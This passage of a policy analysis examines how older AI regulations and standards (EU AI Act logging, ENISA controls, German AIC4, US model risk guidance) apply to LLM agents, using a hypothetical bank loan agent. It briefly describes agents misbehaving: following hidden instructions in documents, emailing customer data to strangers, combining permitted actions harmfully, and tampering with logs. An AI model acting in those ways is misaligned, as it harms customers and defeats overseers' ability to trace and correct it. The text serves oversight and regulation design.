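Logging individual "model requests" works poorly for agents because one loan application may involve 50 of them. If an agent emails one customer's bank statement to another customer, a request log would show that the model produced the command to send it. But an investigator also needs to know whether the wrong address came from a document, the agent's memory or a fault in the email software.

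*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), which predates ChatGPT, lists timestamps, account credentials, inputs, outputs and by-products of processing among the information available to a cloud provider. The next table compares that list with what an investigator would need to investigate an agent. The choice of fields in the table is a judgement.

| Field | In the 2020 list? | What an investigator can find out |
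|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, each step and the step that led to it | No | The order of events, including work passed to another agent |
| Time of each step | Yes | Whether an action came before its approval |
| Account and permissions in force | Account only | Whose authority the agent used |
| Exact input, including documents | Yes | Whether a document contained hidden instructions |
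| Model, version and settings | No | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| Versions of the standing instructions and tool list | No | What the bank had told and allowed the agent to do |
| Memory read and written | No | Whether an earlier case affected this one |
| Each tool call, with its exact contents | No | What the agent tried to do |
| The tool's reply and the actual effect | Arguably, as a by-product | Whether the email went out, and to whom |
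| Exact output | Yes | What the model produced |
| Approvals, with what the reviewer saw | No | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| Blocked actions and alarms | No | Whether there were earlier warnings |

The 2020 list clearly covers three of the twelve fields (25%) and partly covers two more (42% counting partial matches). Newer texts fill several gaps. HITRUST, a US organisation that sets security requirements, includes the model version in its six fields for inputs and outputs. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) adds data sources, tool calls and external actions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that providers ask whether their logs record calls to outside general-purpose models and what those models returned. It also recommends alerts for tampering, which matter more when the agent itself can access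 the log.

A log can meet the draft European standard for Article 12 without containing enough information to explain an accident. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, issued for comment in May 2026, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could meet both conditions and still email the wrong person, and an investigator would also need to find the cause.

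Article 12 is "kept with a new method" because its neutral wording already allows all twelve fields, though it doesn't specify any of them for a loan agent.

The bank also has to keep the records itself. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can arrange for it to retain no data. The AI Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft extends retention until people can identify and attribute the harm.

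The log would be cheap to store. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, one application produces about 4 megabytes of text, and 100 applications a day produce about 146 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a greater concern, since the log would contain the same payslip many times. The bank can store each document once, under restricted access, and record only its hash at each step.

### Whether Germany revised AIC4

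The BSI decided not to update AIC4 because international work on test criteria and methods was still moving quickly, according to its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* page. It does promise there to address reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train most leading LLMs, in a future revision. The BSI wrote the criteria mainly for boosting algorithms, random forests and deep neural networks, with image classification and language processing as typical uses.

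The BSI has written new texts instead of revising AIC4. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from a German security consultancy, describes separate guides to AI in the federal government and in finance. In July 2026 the BSI published a draft audit framework called A5, whose first criteria form a baseline independent of technology and application, according to usd's *A5* (2026). Comments closed on 31 August. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, the BSI also replaced the 2020 edition of C5, the general cloud catalogue that AIC4 extends, with C5:2026. An auditor using AIC4 today therefore adds an unrevised AI catalogue to a revised cloud catalogue.

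### Incidents without an obvious event

Older definitions of a reportable incident work best when harm occurs at a known time. The AI Act's definition narrowed in one way that matters for agents. The 2021 proposal included incidents that "might have led" to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but the adopted Act covers these harms only when they occur. The adopted definition also adds breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

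If software blocks the loan agent as it tries to send 10,000 bank statements to a stranger, the bank learns something important but probably has nothing to report under the Act. *Standards for trustworthy AI* observes that near misses often become visible only when someone analyses the logs. An older US rule for medical devices handles near misses better, because it requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

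A definition can also miss harm that no single action causes. Chu emphasises that agents can cause harm by combining actions that were each authorised. If the loan agent did this by combining its permissions to read statements and send email, a system that checks only for forbidden actions would record nothing unusual. Investigators may also never trace the harm from a corrupted memory to the document that corrupted it.

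The Act counts serious harm to property, but it is also unclear whether a provider should add small losses together. If the chatbot tells 20,000 customers the wrong fee and each loses €40, the total is €800,000, but no customer has suffered a serious loss.

General laws cover some of these cases. The GDPR treats accidental disclosure of personal data through a security failure as a breach, whether or not AI was involved. If the agent sends a statement to the wrong person through such a failure, the bank must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Financial firms must separately report serious technology incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Nannini and colleagues note that reports under different EU laws still have different deadlines, formats and recipients, so one email could require several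 reports.

The older definitions are best described as "amended". For its own purposes, the bank could count as an incident any attempt by the agent to act outside its permissions or task, even if software blocked it, and any error that affected more than a set number of customers. An examiner could check the bank's reports against that rule if the log includes both blocked and completed actions.

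## Does neutral, outcome-based wording last longer?

Because Article 12 of the EU AI Act is worded openly, it still suits an agent's logs but doesn't specify which fields the bank should record. Lawmakers often accept this lack of detail because they expect open wording to last. That expectation combines two claims: that requirements which name no technology outlast those that do, and that requirements which state a result outlast those that prescribe a technique or an activity. Process-based duties such as "Conduct a risk analysis" name no technology, but they don't state a result either.

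"Lasting" here means only that a provision still holds for LLMs and agents, which it can do without ever having made anyone safer.

### The case for open wording

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, tested the principle of technology neutrality on electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and devices for cybercrime. He concluded that legislation should be abstract enough to last but still give people enough legal certainty. The right balance depends on the rule's goal, how quickly the technology changes, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. These criteria conflict for the loan agent. AI changes quickly, which favours abstract wording, but a bank that wants to launch an agent next month needs to know now what the law requires.

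The European Commission has been more confident. Its 2021 proposal aimed for a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible" (quoted in Ojanen, 2025, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*). In a later Q&A, the Commission said that the Act sets "result-oriented requirements" and leaves technical solutions to standards and codes of practice.

Another argument for neutral wording is that a narrow list of techniques would cause problems from the day it took effect. In early 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the definition, *What's in a Name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023) warned that a law limited to machine learning would be easy to evade. A developer could train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code. This would be trivial for the bank's scoring model, because its twenty weights fit into one line of arithmetic. Other companies might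 choose a simpler method just to escape the law, even if it worked less well.

Yet the broad definition that Renda and Engler defended as technologically neutral came with Annex I, the Commission's list of techniques. They saw the list as an advantage because the Commission could have extended it without waiting years for a new law.

### Objections from copyright and wiretapping

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, noted that supporters of technology neutrality use the term in several senses, and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. The debate over the AI Act supports his point, because participants invoked neutrality both to narrow the law and to widen it. Ojanen describes how the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accused the Act of violating neutrality because it covered more than uninterpretable machine learning. The European Parliament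 wanted a neutral definition so that the Act would also cover future systems.

US copyright law has relied on neutral wording for half a century. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises four problems that Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, found with this approach:

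- Legislators can't predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a technology they haven't imagined.
- The rule has a blurred edge, and people may spend years in court over it because legislators assume that a neutral law needs no updating.
- Results depend on the judge's perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability.
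- Extending old rights to new technology favours established businesses.

Linford agrees with much of this but replies that specific wording has similar problems. If a law lists several narrow categories, each has its own unclear boundary, and a court has to compare a new technology with all of them. For example, it is unclear which item in Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers prompt injection.

There is also a democratic argument for specific laws. Ojanen cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argues that they make parliaments reconsider a subject more regularly. For example, a 1986 American statute on tracing calls referred to "numbers dialed". This wording covered mobile phones but fitted the internet badly, so Congress had to decide what the police could collect online, and did so in 2001. By contrast, Congress used neutral wording in 1994 when it required telecommunications carriers to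 make their networks easy to wiretap. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended that law to broadband and internet calls without a new vote in Congress.

On this view, a law that stops fitting is useful because it shows legislators that the facts have changed, but somebody then has to act. When "quantitative estimates" stopped describing what banks' newest systems produce, US agencies responded by excluding generative and agentic AI from their guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion column, accepts that rigidly applying the old guidance to LLMs was slowing careful deployment, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement.

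### Why so many survivors require a process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a better explanation than neutrality of which requirements last. It divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, and classifies rules by the stage they target. Technology-based rules specify how firms act, performance-based rules specify the outputs, and management-based rules require firms to plan. These three types correspond closely to technique-specific, outcome-based and process-based wording.

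Performance-based rules need outputs that the government can measure easily. Technology-based rules work well when firms resemble each other and their technology is stable. Where neither set of conditions holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, because firms know more than the government about their own risks.

The bank's scoring model meets both conditions fairly well. An examiner can compare its forecasts with defaults, and banks have used similar methods for decades. LLMs meet neither condition, because companies use them for unrelated tasks, suppliers replace them often, and marking free text is expensive. Under a framework from 2003, process-based rules should therefore suit LLMs best.

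A process rule can still be specific enough to check. US meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to identify the hazards at each stage, choose the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit for each point and keep records. Each firm chooses its own limits, but an inspector can check the firm's records against them.

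Evidence on whether such rules work is mixed. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on about 31,000 US manufacturing plants to study planning rules for toxic chemicals that 14 states adopted in the 1990s, and found that the rules measurably improved environmental performance. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubt that the benefits of management-based strategies are large or reliable enough to make them the main tool for environmental protection. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow it.

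### Eighty-six verdicts by wording

The next table shows the audit's verdicts on 86 older provisions. Where verdicts differ between firms or systems, it uses those for the bank and its agent. "Hold" combines "kept" and "kept with a new method". No second coder has checked the audit's labels or verdicts.

| Wording | Provisions | Hold | Amended | Failed | Share that hold | Share without uncheckable clauses |
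|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 43 | 34 | 8 | 1 | 79% | 25 of 34 (74%) |
| Outcome-based | 25 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 72% | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Technique-specific | 14 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 36% | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Definitions | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| All | 86 | 57 | 22 | 7 | 66% | 37 of 65 (57%) |

The provisions come from these texts, with the number that hold in each class:

| Text | Process | Outcome | Technique | Definition |
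|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's controls, 2021 | 18 of 19 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 12 | |
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Medical device principles, 2021 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | | |
| AMLAS safety cases, 2021 | 3 of 6 | | | |
| German cloud criteria (AIC4), 2021 | 3 of 6 | | | |
| UK guidance on explanations, 2020 | | 4 of 6 | | |
| US model risk guidance, 2011 | 1 of 2 | | | 0 of 1 |
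| New York bias audits, 2021 | | | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| FDA plan for changes, 2019 | 1 of 1 | | | |
| Singapore's oversight matrix, 2020 | 0 of 1 | | | |
| OECD definition, 2019 | | | | 0 of 1 |

Duties to test, log, monitor or plan count as process-based. The five abilities of a human overseer and the UK's six kinds of explanation count as outcome-based because they specify what a person must be able to do or learn and leave the method open. Five of the medical principles concern activities, such as testing and monitoring, and the other five describe the resulting data, model or information. Definitions have their own row because they don't require anything. New York's definition of "simplified output" counts as amended because it may not cover written summaries.

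There is fairly good evidence that neutral wording lasts longer. Process-based and outcome-based provisions, nearly all of which name no technology, hold in 52 of 68 cases (76%), compared with 36% for provisions that name a technique. There is less evidence that focusing on outcomes helps, because process-based provisions hold slightly more often than outcome-based ones.

These differences depend on which texts and which type of organization are considered. In ENISA's list, 95% of process-based controls hold, compared with 50% of outcome-based ones. In the other texts the order reverses, with 67% for processes and 79% for outcomes. If the table used ENISA's verdicts for a model developer instead of the bank, the shares would be 81% for processes, 60% for outcomes and 50% for techniques. Naming a technique was less of a disadvantage for the developer, which trains its own model.

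The table also leaves out the attack catalogues, whose entries MITRE and NIST classified by relevance without applying the four tests. On the broader count, 28 of the 31 oldest entries in MITRE's catalogue still apply, as do 5 of the 15 predictive attacks in NIST's index. Adding these entries to the table would raise the share for technique-specific wording from 36% to 63%. Attacks seem to last longer than defences. A catalogue entry stays relevant as long as somebody could use the attack, whereas a defence has to keep working.

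The provisions are also few and related. Of the 14 technique-specific ones, 12 come from one ENISA report. Even if the 14 were an independent sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 61%.

The classes also started out unequal. Firms had kept inventories, controlled access and handled incidents through several generations of computers before ENISA applied these practices to machine learning. Controls that worked on only one kind of system had mostly disappeared by then, so the process-based class was made up largely of controls that had already outlasted earlier changes in technology. Most of the named techniques came from recent research. Among the 16 controls that ENISA listed specifically for machine learning, both process-based ones hold for the bank, along with two of the four outcome-based ones (50%) and four of the ten techniques (40%). The difference between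 those last two classes rests on very few controls.

### Clauses that cannot fail

A vague clause can survive any change in technology, so the last column of the main table excludes 21 provisions that fail a strict version of the checkability test. A provision fails if an outsider with full access to the firm's records could not name evidence that would prove a breach.

| Text | Excluded provisions | Reason |
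|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Five controls on following existing policies or requirements | The content depends on whatever those policies contain |
| ENISA | Maintaining security over time, reliable sources, resilient design, unbiased models, resilience to the environment | No measure or minimum level |
| AI Act proposal | Resilience to attacks, transparency to deployers | "Appropriate" or sufficient levels without a measure |
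| AI Act proposal | Overseers' understanding, awareness of bias and interpretation of outputs | The provider has to enable these abilities but not show that anyone has them |
| Medical principles | Expertise, good engineering, human–AI teams, representative data, reference standards, model design | General aims without a required amount of evidence |

Of these 21 provisions, 20 had counted as holding. Removing them lowers the share that held most for outcome-based wording, from 72% to 54%, while the share for process-based wording falls only from 79% to 74%. It is easier to check whether a bank has tested its agent than whether the agent is "resilient".

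Removing these 20 clauses from the table is more lenient than counting them as failures. The audit's rules reserve "kept" for provisions that pass all four tests, but the earlier verdicts applied the checkability test leniently. If the clauses stayed in the table and counted as not holding, outcome-based wording would have the lowest share that held, at 28%, compared with 36% for techniques and 58% for processes. This seems too harsh, because a standard or a court can later give a vague duty a measurable meaning. But until that happens, much of the apparent durability of outcome-based wording comes from clauses that nobody could show to have been broken.

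### Three awkward cases

Wording that names no technology can still unintentionally describe a particular one. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI named no techniques, but it had to be revised because it assumed the outputs and objectives of earlier systems. The EU's 2021 draft AI Act listed techniques and covered LLMs without difficulty.

The 2011 US guidance on model risk is harder to score. Its main duties still make sense for a loan agent, but the 2026 revision doesn't apply to one, so it is little help to a bank looking for current guidance on its agent. The guidance's wording about validation has lasted better than its scope. The opinion column in American Banker argues that the old guidance assumed individual models, each with a named owner and validator, whereas agents pass work to one another.

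New York's bias formula is the best counterexample to the claim that outcome-based wording lasts longer. It prescribes an exact calculation and sets no required result, yet it still works for LLMs that rank job applicants. The formula dates only from 2023, but federal guidelines have compared selection rates since 1978.

The method has lasted because it is specific about the evidence (counts of people and decisions) and neutral about the tool. ENISA's advice to enlarge the training data is specific about the inside of the model, so it stopped being useful when researchers learned more about how poisoning works. A drafter can therefore choose to be specific about some parts of a requirement and neutral about others.

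### Three governments against the chapter on models

The EU faced this choice when it added rules for general-purpose AI models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper to a two-tier approach that would set stricter rules for some models than for others. They argued that it would conflict with the Act's technology-neutral nature, because the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe and other industry groups made a similar argument that month. Legislators still agreed on two tiers, with training compute as the main trigger for the stricter one.

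Ojanen reached the opposite conclusion from the three governments. The Act's departures from neutrality, above all its rules for general-purpose models, made it more future-proof, he argues, and without them it would have been "severely outdated". He analysed nine policy documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the Act, the Commission's proposal, the three governments' paper, and statements from industry and civil society. He compared how they used the terms and examined how neutrality affects the Act's definition of AI, its approach to risk and its enforcement. He concludes that what matters is whether a provision widens or narrows the law's scope as technology develops.

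This is partly true by definition. If a law counts as future-proof when its scope is wide enough to cover new technology, any added chapter that widens the scope makes it more future-proof. The documents are also mostly arguments about what the Act should do, so they contain little evidence about how well it works. Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's real resilience will depend on enforcement.

Ojanen is still more persuasive than the three governments. They were right, as he concedes, that a compute threshold singles out one kind of technology. But a developer can release a model before anyone has decided what to use it for, and then there is no application to regulate. Once a bank has built a loan agent on the model, the bank can test the agent but can't document how the developer trained the model. Even a neutrally worded law would have left that gap open if it regulated only applications.

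The governments' objection is stronger against the compute threshold than against the duties it triggers. Ojanen mentions DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a capable model that needed relatively little compute, and the threshold could miss such models. The work of evaluating a model, assessing its risks and reporting incidents doesn't depend on how much compute the model used.

Even the supposedly neutral part of the Act relies on a list. Annex III names the areas in which a use can be high-risk, and Ojanen points out that the Commission can add new uses only within those areas. The list does not refer to any technique, but an agent that causes harm in an unlisted area would still be outside the high-risk rules.

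### What open wording costs

Open wording leaves companies unsure how to comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) explains that a company can easily follow a rule that requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will achieve a required result. Small companies find this particularly hard, so some neutral rules include examples of compliant technology.

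Vague wording can lead to much more testing, even for a simple agent. Suppose its builder doesn't know whether "appropriate" accuracy means a wrong income in fewer than one application in 100 or fewer than one in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 error-free test applications for the looser limit and about 3,000 for the stricter one. Builders can't tell from the Act which limit applies, so a cautious one may run ten times as many tests as the law requires, while a less cautious competitor may run too few.

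The EU leaves the detail to standards bodies. For high-risk systems, these are mainly CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations in which industry has a large role. Many providers can then assess their own compliance with the resulting standards. Ojanen expects expert involvement to make the Act more flexible, but he also warns of regulatory capture and of political decisions hidden in technical language. For example, the acceptable error rate for a loan agent determines how many applicants lose a loan because of a misread payslip, even though setting it looks like an engineering question. Those applicants have little say in a standards committee.

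Standards also take time. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by the end of April 2025. CEN released its draft trustworthiness framework, which covers logging among other subjects, for comment in May 2026, more than a year after that deadline. After the comment period, the standards bodies must revise and approve the text. The Commission must then publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply.

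The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that postponed them, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports the new dates:

| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
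| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for credit assessment and 12 months for products. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were pleased, though they still had to disclose their chatbots to customers from August.

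The missing standards were an important reason for the postponement, but not the only one. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet open-ended requirements before the promised detail was available. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places the amendments in a wider campaign for simplification and competitiveness. She considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and concludes that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

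Open wording explains only part of the difference in dates, because telling customers that they are talking to a machine is easier than proving that a credit system is accurate, however the two duties are worded. Still, a bank can learn how to meet the disclosure duty by reading the Act, while for accuracy it has to wait for a standard or guess.

The postponement also weakens the evidence in the audit. Thirteen of the 86 provisions come from the AI Act proposal, and nine of them hold, but so far no one has had to comply with them. No bank will have to follow them for a credit system until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

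## Writing requirements that can be updated

Banks and their suppliers need to secure agents long before December 2027, and legislators can't amend a law every time somebody finds a new attack. Drafters can ease both problems by dividing a clause into three layers: a lasting purpose, a duty to choose a method and justify it with evidence, and a dated list of current techniques. This format is a proposal based on the audit, not an issued standard, but some issuers already use parts of it. ETSI puts implementation examples in separate documents. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document how they considered measures against a risk, which options they had and why they chose as they did.

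### What each layer is for

The purpose identifies the harm that the clause should reduce. Auditors and courts can rely on it when the rest of the clause no longer fits. A purpose can be so vague that nobody could breach it, or it can be tied to a technology without naming one. For example, "Protect the accuracy of predictions" would not have covered most of what a chatbot writes.

The duty establishes who must act, what they must decide and what evidence they must keep. It can easily turn into paperwork, because a team can pick the method it already uses and write the reasons afterwards. Drafters can make this harder by requiring firms to set a pass mark before they test and to act on the result. Massachusetts left out the requirement to act when it made firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but let them ignore the plans.

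A small firm can use the list to see what would satisfy the duty this year. The list needs a date, a review date and an owner with the staff and authority to change it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that Colorado's original AI Act gave firms similar certainty by recognising NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

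A list of techniques fails when its owner neglects it or when firms assume it is complete. Until the list's review date, a firm that uses a listed technique should only have to show that it works in the firm's own system. If the owner misses that date, the firm should have to justify the technique as it would an unlisted one. Neglect then creates extra work for firms but doesn't leave the public unprotected.

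### Adversarial training, rewritten

ENISA's 2021 wording was "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset". The dates and owners in this rewrite and the next two are only examples.

| Layer | New wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the harm that anyone can cause by manipulating an AI system's inputs. |
| Duty | Before using a system, and after any change to its model, instructions or tools, a firm must list the harmful results that a hostile input could cause. For each result, it must set the highest attack success rate it will accept, choose protective measures, and test them with attackers who know about them and can try repeatedly. It must record the options it rejected and its reasons. It must not use the system for any task on which attacks exceed the limit. The supervisor may require a stricter limit. |
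| List | Version of 1 December 2026. Owner: the supervisor's security team. Next review: 1 June 2027. For models that return a score or class: training on adversarial examples. For chatbots: training on known attacks, and a separate classifier for inputs. For agents: access to one case at a time, fixed recipients for messages, and approval before irreversible actions. Not sufficient alone: more training data, or defensive distillation. |

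The rewritten requirement passes the reach test for the scoring model, the chatbot and the agent, because "inputs" covers both a payslip with hidden instructions and a debt in the wrong category. A bank that only rents its model can meet the requirement by choosing measures around the model. The new wording also serves the requirement's purpose better than the original, because limits on an agent's access still reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

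Checkability is harder to achieve. An examiner can repeat the tests and see from the dates whether the bank set its limit before testing. But without the last sentence of the duty, the bank could have accepted a 50% success rate for attacks and still complied. The tests also cover only the attacks the testers thought of. If 300 attempts all fail, the bank can claim a success rate below about 1% for attacks of that kind, but a new kind of attack might succeed every time.

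### Explainable models, rewritten

ENISA wanted firms to build explainable models "even if it means simplifying them".

| Layer | New wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Enable people to find and correct mistakes in decisions and advice that significantly affect them. |
| Duty | For each such decision or piece of advice, the firm must record the facts it used, their sources, the rules it applied and what the AI system contributed. It must choose a way to explain these to the person affected. Before use, it must set a pass mark and test whether people can find planted errors with the explanation. If no method passes, it must use a simpler model or leave the decision to a person. |
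| List | Version of 1 December 2026. Owner: the data protection authority. Next review: 1 December 2027. For scoring models: the contribution of each fact. For systems that read documents: each extracted fact beside its source, and repeat runs with one fact changed. For chatbots: the passage that supports the answer. Not sufficient alone: a model's own account of its reasoning. |

This version of the requirement keeps ENISA's advice to simplify, but only as a fallback. It covers the chatbot because misstating a repayment fee counts as advice that can cost a customer money. The bank can comply without understanding how an LLM works internally. For example, if the bank shows 40 volunteers a refusal based on a mistyped income and 34 of them find the error, the true rate at which people would find it is probably between 71% and 93%. An examiner could repeat the test with other volunteers.

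The rewrite only partly passes the purpose test. An applicant can notice a wrong income on her own form, but not that the system refuses too many people from her district. A firm that understood its model might discover this from the weights, so the clause must be paired with a duty to compare results between groups. "Significantly" also needs a definition, or the bank could decide that fees below €500 don't count.

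### "Quantitative estimates", rewritten

A definition alone does not require anyone to do anything, so in this rewrite of the 2011 US definition of a model, the middle layer combines the definition with a duty to apply it.

| Layer | New wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring under review any system that could harm the bank or its customers through errors that nobody can rule out by reading its rules. |
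| Definition and duty | A model is a method that turns inputs into outputs by using assumptions, estimates or learned parameters. Outputs include numbers, classes, text and actions. The bank must list its models, record why it left any system off the list, and match its checks to the harm that an error could cause. Where one model's output feeds another, it must also assess them together. |
| List | Version of 1 December 2026. Owner: the banking agencies. Next review: 1 December 2027. Models: credit scores, chatbots that answer customers, agents that file applications. Not models: interest calculators, checks for empty fields. These examples do not narrow the definition. |

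All three of the bank's systems now count as models, and so does a credit score whose weights a committee chose. The last sentence of the duty applies when the agent passes an income figure to the scoring model. An examiner can check the bank's list against its software contracts and ask about anything missing.

The new definition could cover too much, since a spelling checker also has learned parameters. Suppose a bank with 40 models finds that it has 400 under the new wording. Sorting them at half an hour each would take 200 hours, which is manageable, but validating the extra 360 at two weeks each would take one person about 14 years. The new wording is therefore feasible only because the bank can match its checks to the possible harm, and supervisors would have to accept very light checks for most of the models.

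A wider definition would not tell banks how to validate a chatbot. If the US agencies want to work that out before widening the definition, an explicit transition period would leave less of a gap than an exclusion with no end date.

### How fast real texts have changed

Each of these layers needs a different route for updates. Issuers have tried several, at very different speeds:

| Route | Example | Speed |
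|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act | Five and a half months from proposal to political agreement |
| Delegated power | The European Commission changes the Act's compute threshold or adds a high-risk use | Normally three months for objections, after the Commission has drafted and adopted the change |
| Supplement to a stable text | NIST's Generative AI Profile | 18 months after the main framework, 20 after ChatGPT |
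| A new framework for each technology | Singapore's frameworks for generative AI (May 2024) and agents (January 2026) | 18 months after ChatGPT, and about a year after agents began to spread |
| Running catalogue | MITRE ATLAS | 11 months after ChatGPT for prompt injection; monthly releases since spring 2026 |

Legislators moved faster than their reputation suggests. According to Dhiman, the European Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 and negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026. They had a strong incentive because the August deadline was close, and a postponement is easier to agree on than a new technical requirement. But the package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

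The Act's delegated powers already separate the layers to some extent. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and can add high-risk uses within the existing areas of Annex III, but only the legislature can add a new area. This division is sensible because an official who updates a list of techniques should not be able to decide which parts of the economy the law covers.

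NIST published its main framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, and kept it in place when it added the profile in July 2024. Dhiman reports that the profile has more than 200 suggested actions, all linked to the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations could keep the structure they had already adopted, but they had to wait a year and a half for the details. Barrett and colleagues, working outside NIST, provided some of that detail sooner in the first version of their Berkeley profile in 2023. Their January 2025 version incorporated NIST's new actions but deferred coverage of agents to a future edition.

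Singapore's approach lets each framework suit its technology, and the country updated the one for agents after only four months. But a bank with a scoring model, a chatbot and an agent may have to combine three documents and work out which one applies when the agent calls the scoring model.

MITRE can update its catalogue, ATLAS, the fastest because nobody is required to follow it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new process for "rapid response" reports on major incidents, and a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. Legal requirements that changed this quickly would be hard to comply with. ATLAS gained 35 techniques in the eight months to May 2026, or more than four a month. If a bank needed two days to test its agent against each, it would spend about nine working days a month on the new techniques alone.

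A regulator could adopt a fixed version of the catalogue twice a year, with urgent additions only for attacks that criminals have used. It should also keep every old version, since MITRE edits existing entries and a bank may later have to prove what the list contained when it ran its tests.

### Numbers that stand in for capability

A numeric trigger belongs in the dated list, because it usually measures something easier to count than the danger it represents. The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, counts only the calculations in a model's training. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year. After *t* years, a developer can match the original threshold model with

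$$C_t=\frac{10^{25}}{g^{\,t}}$$

If *g* is 3, which is an invented value, the figure has fallen to about 6 × 10^23 in the two and a half years since the EU adopted the Act, so a developer can stay below the threshold without cheating.

Recent disclosures suggest that this problem is real. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

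Anthropic treated a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The lower threshold would cover more models, but efficiency gains would eventually make it outdated too.

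On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

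Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would account for more efficient pretraining.

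It would not take account of what happens afterwards. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal on 4 December but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as 凤凰网科技 and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report them, illustrate the objection:

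| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
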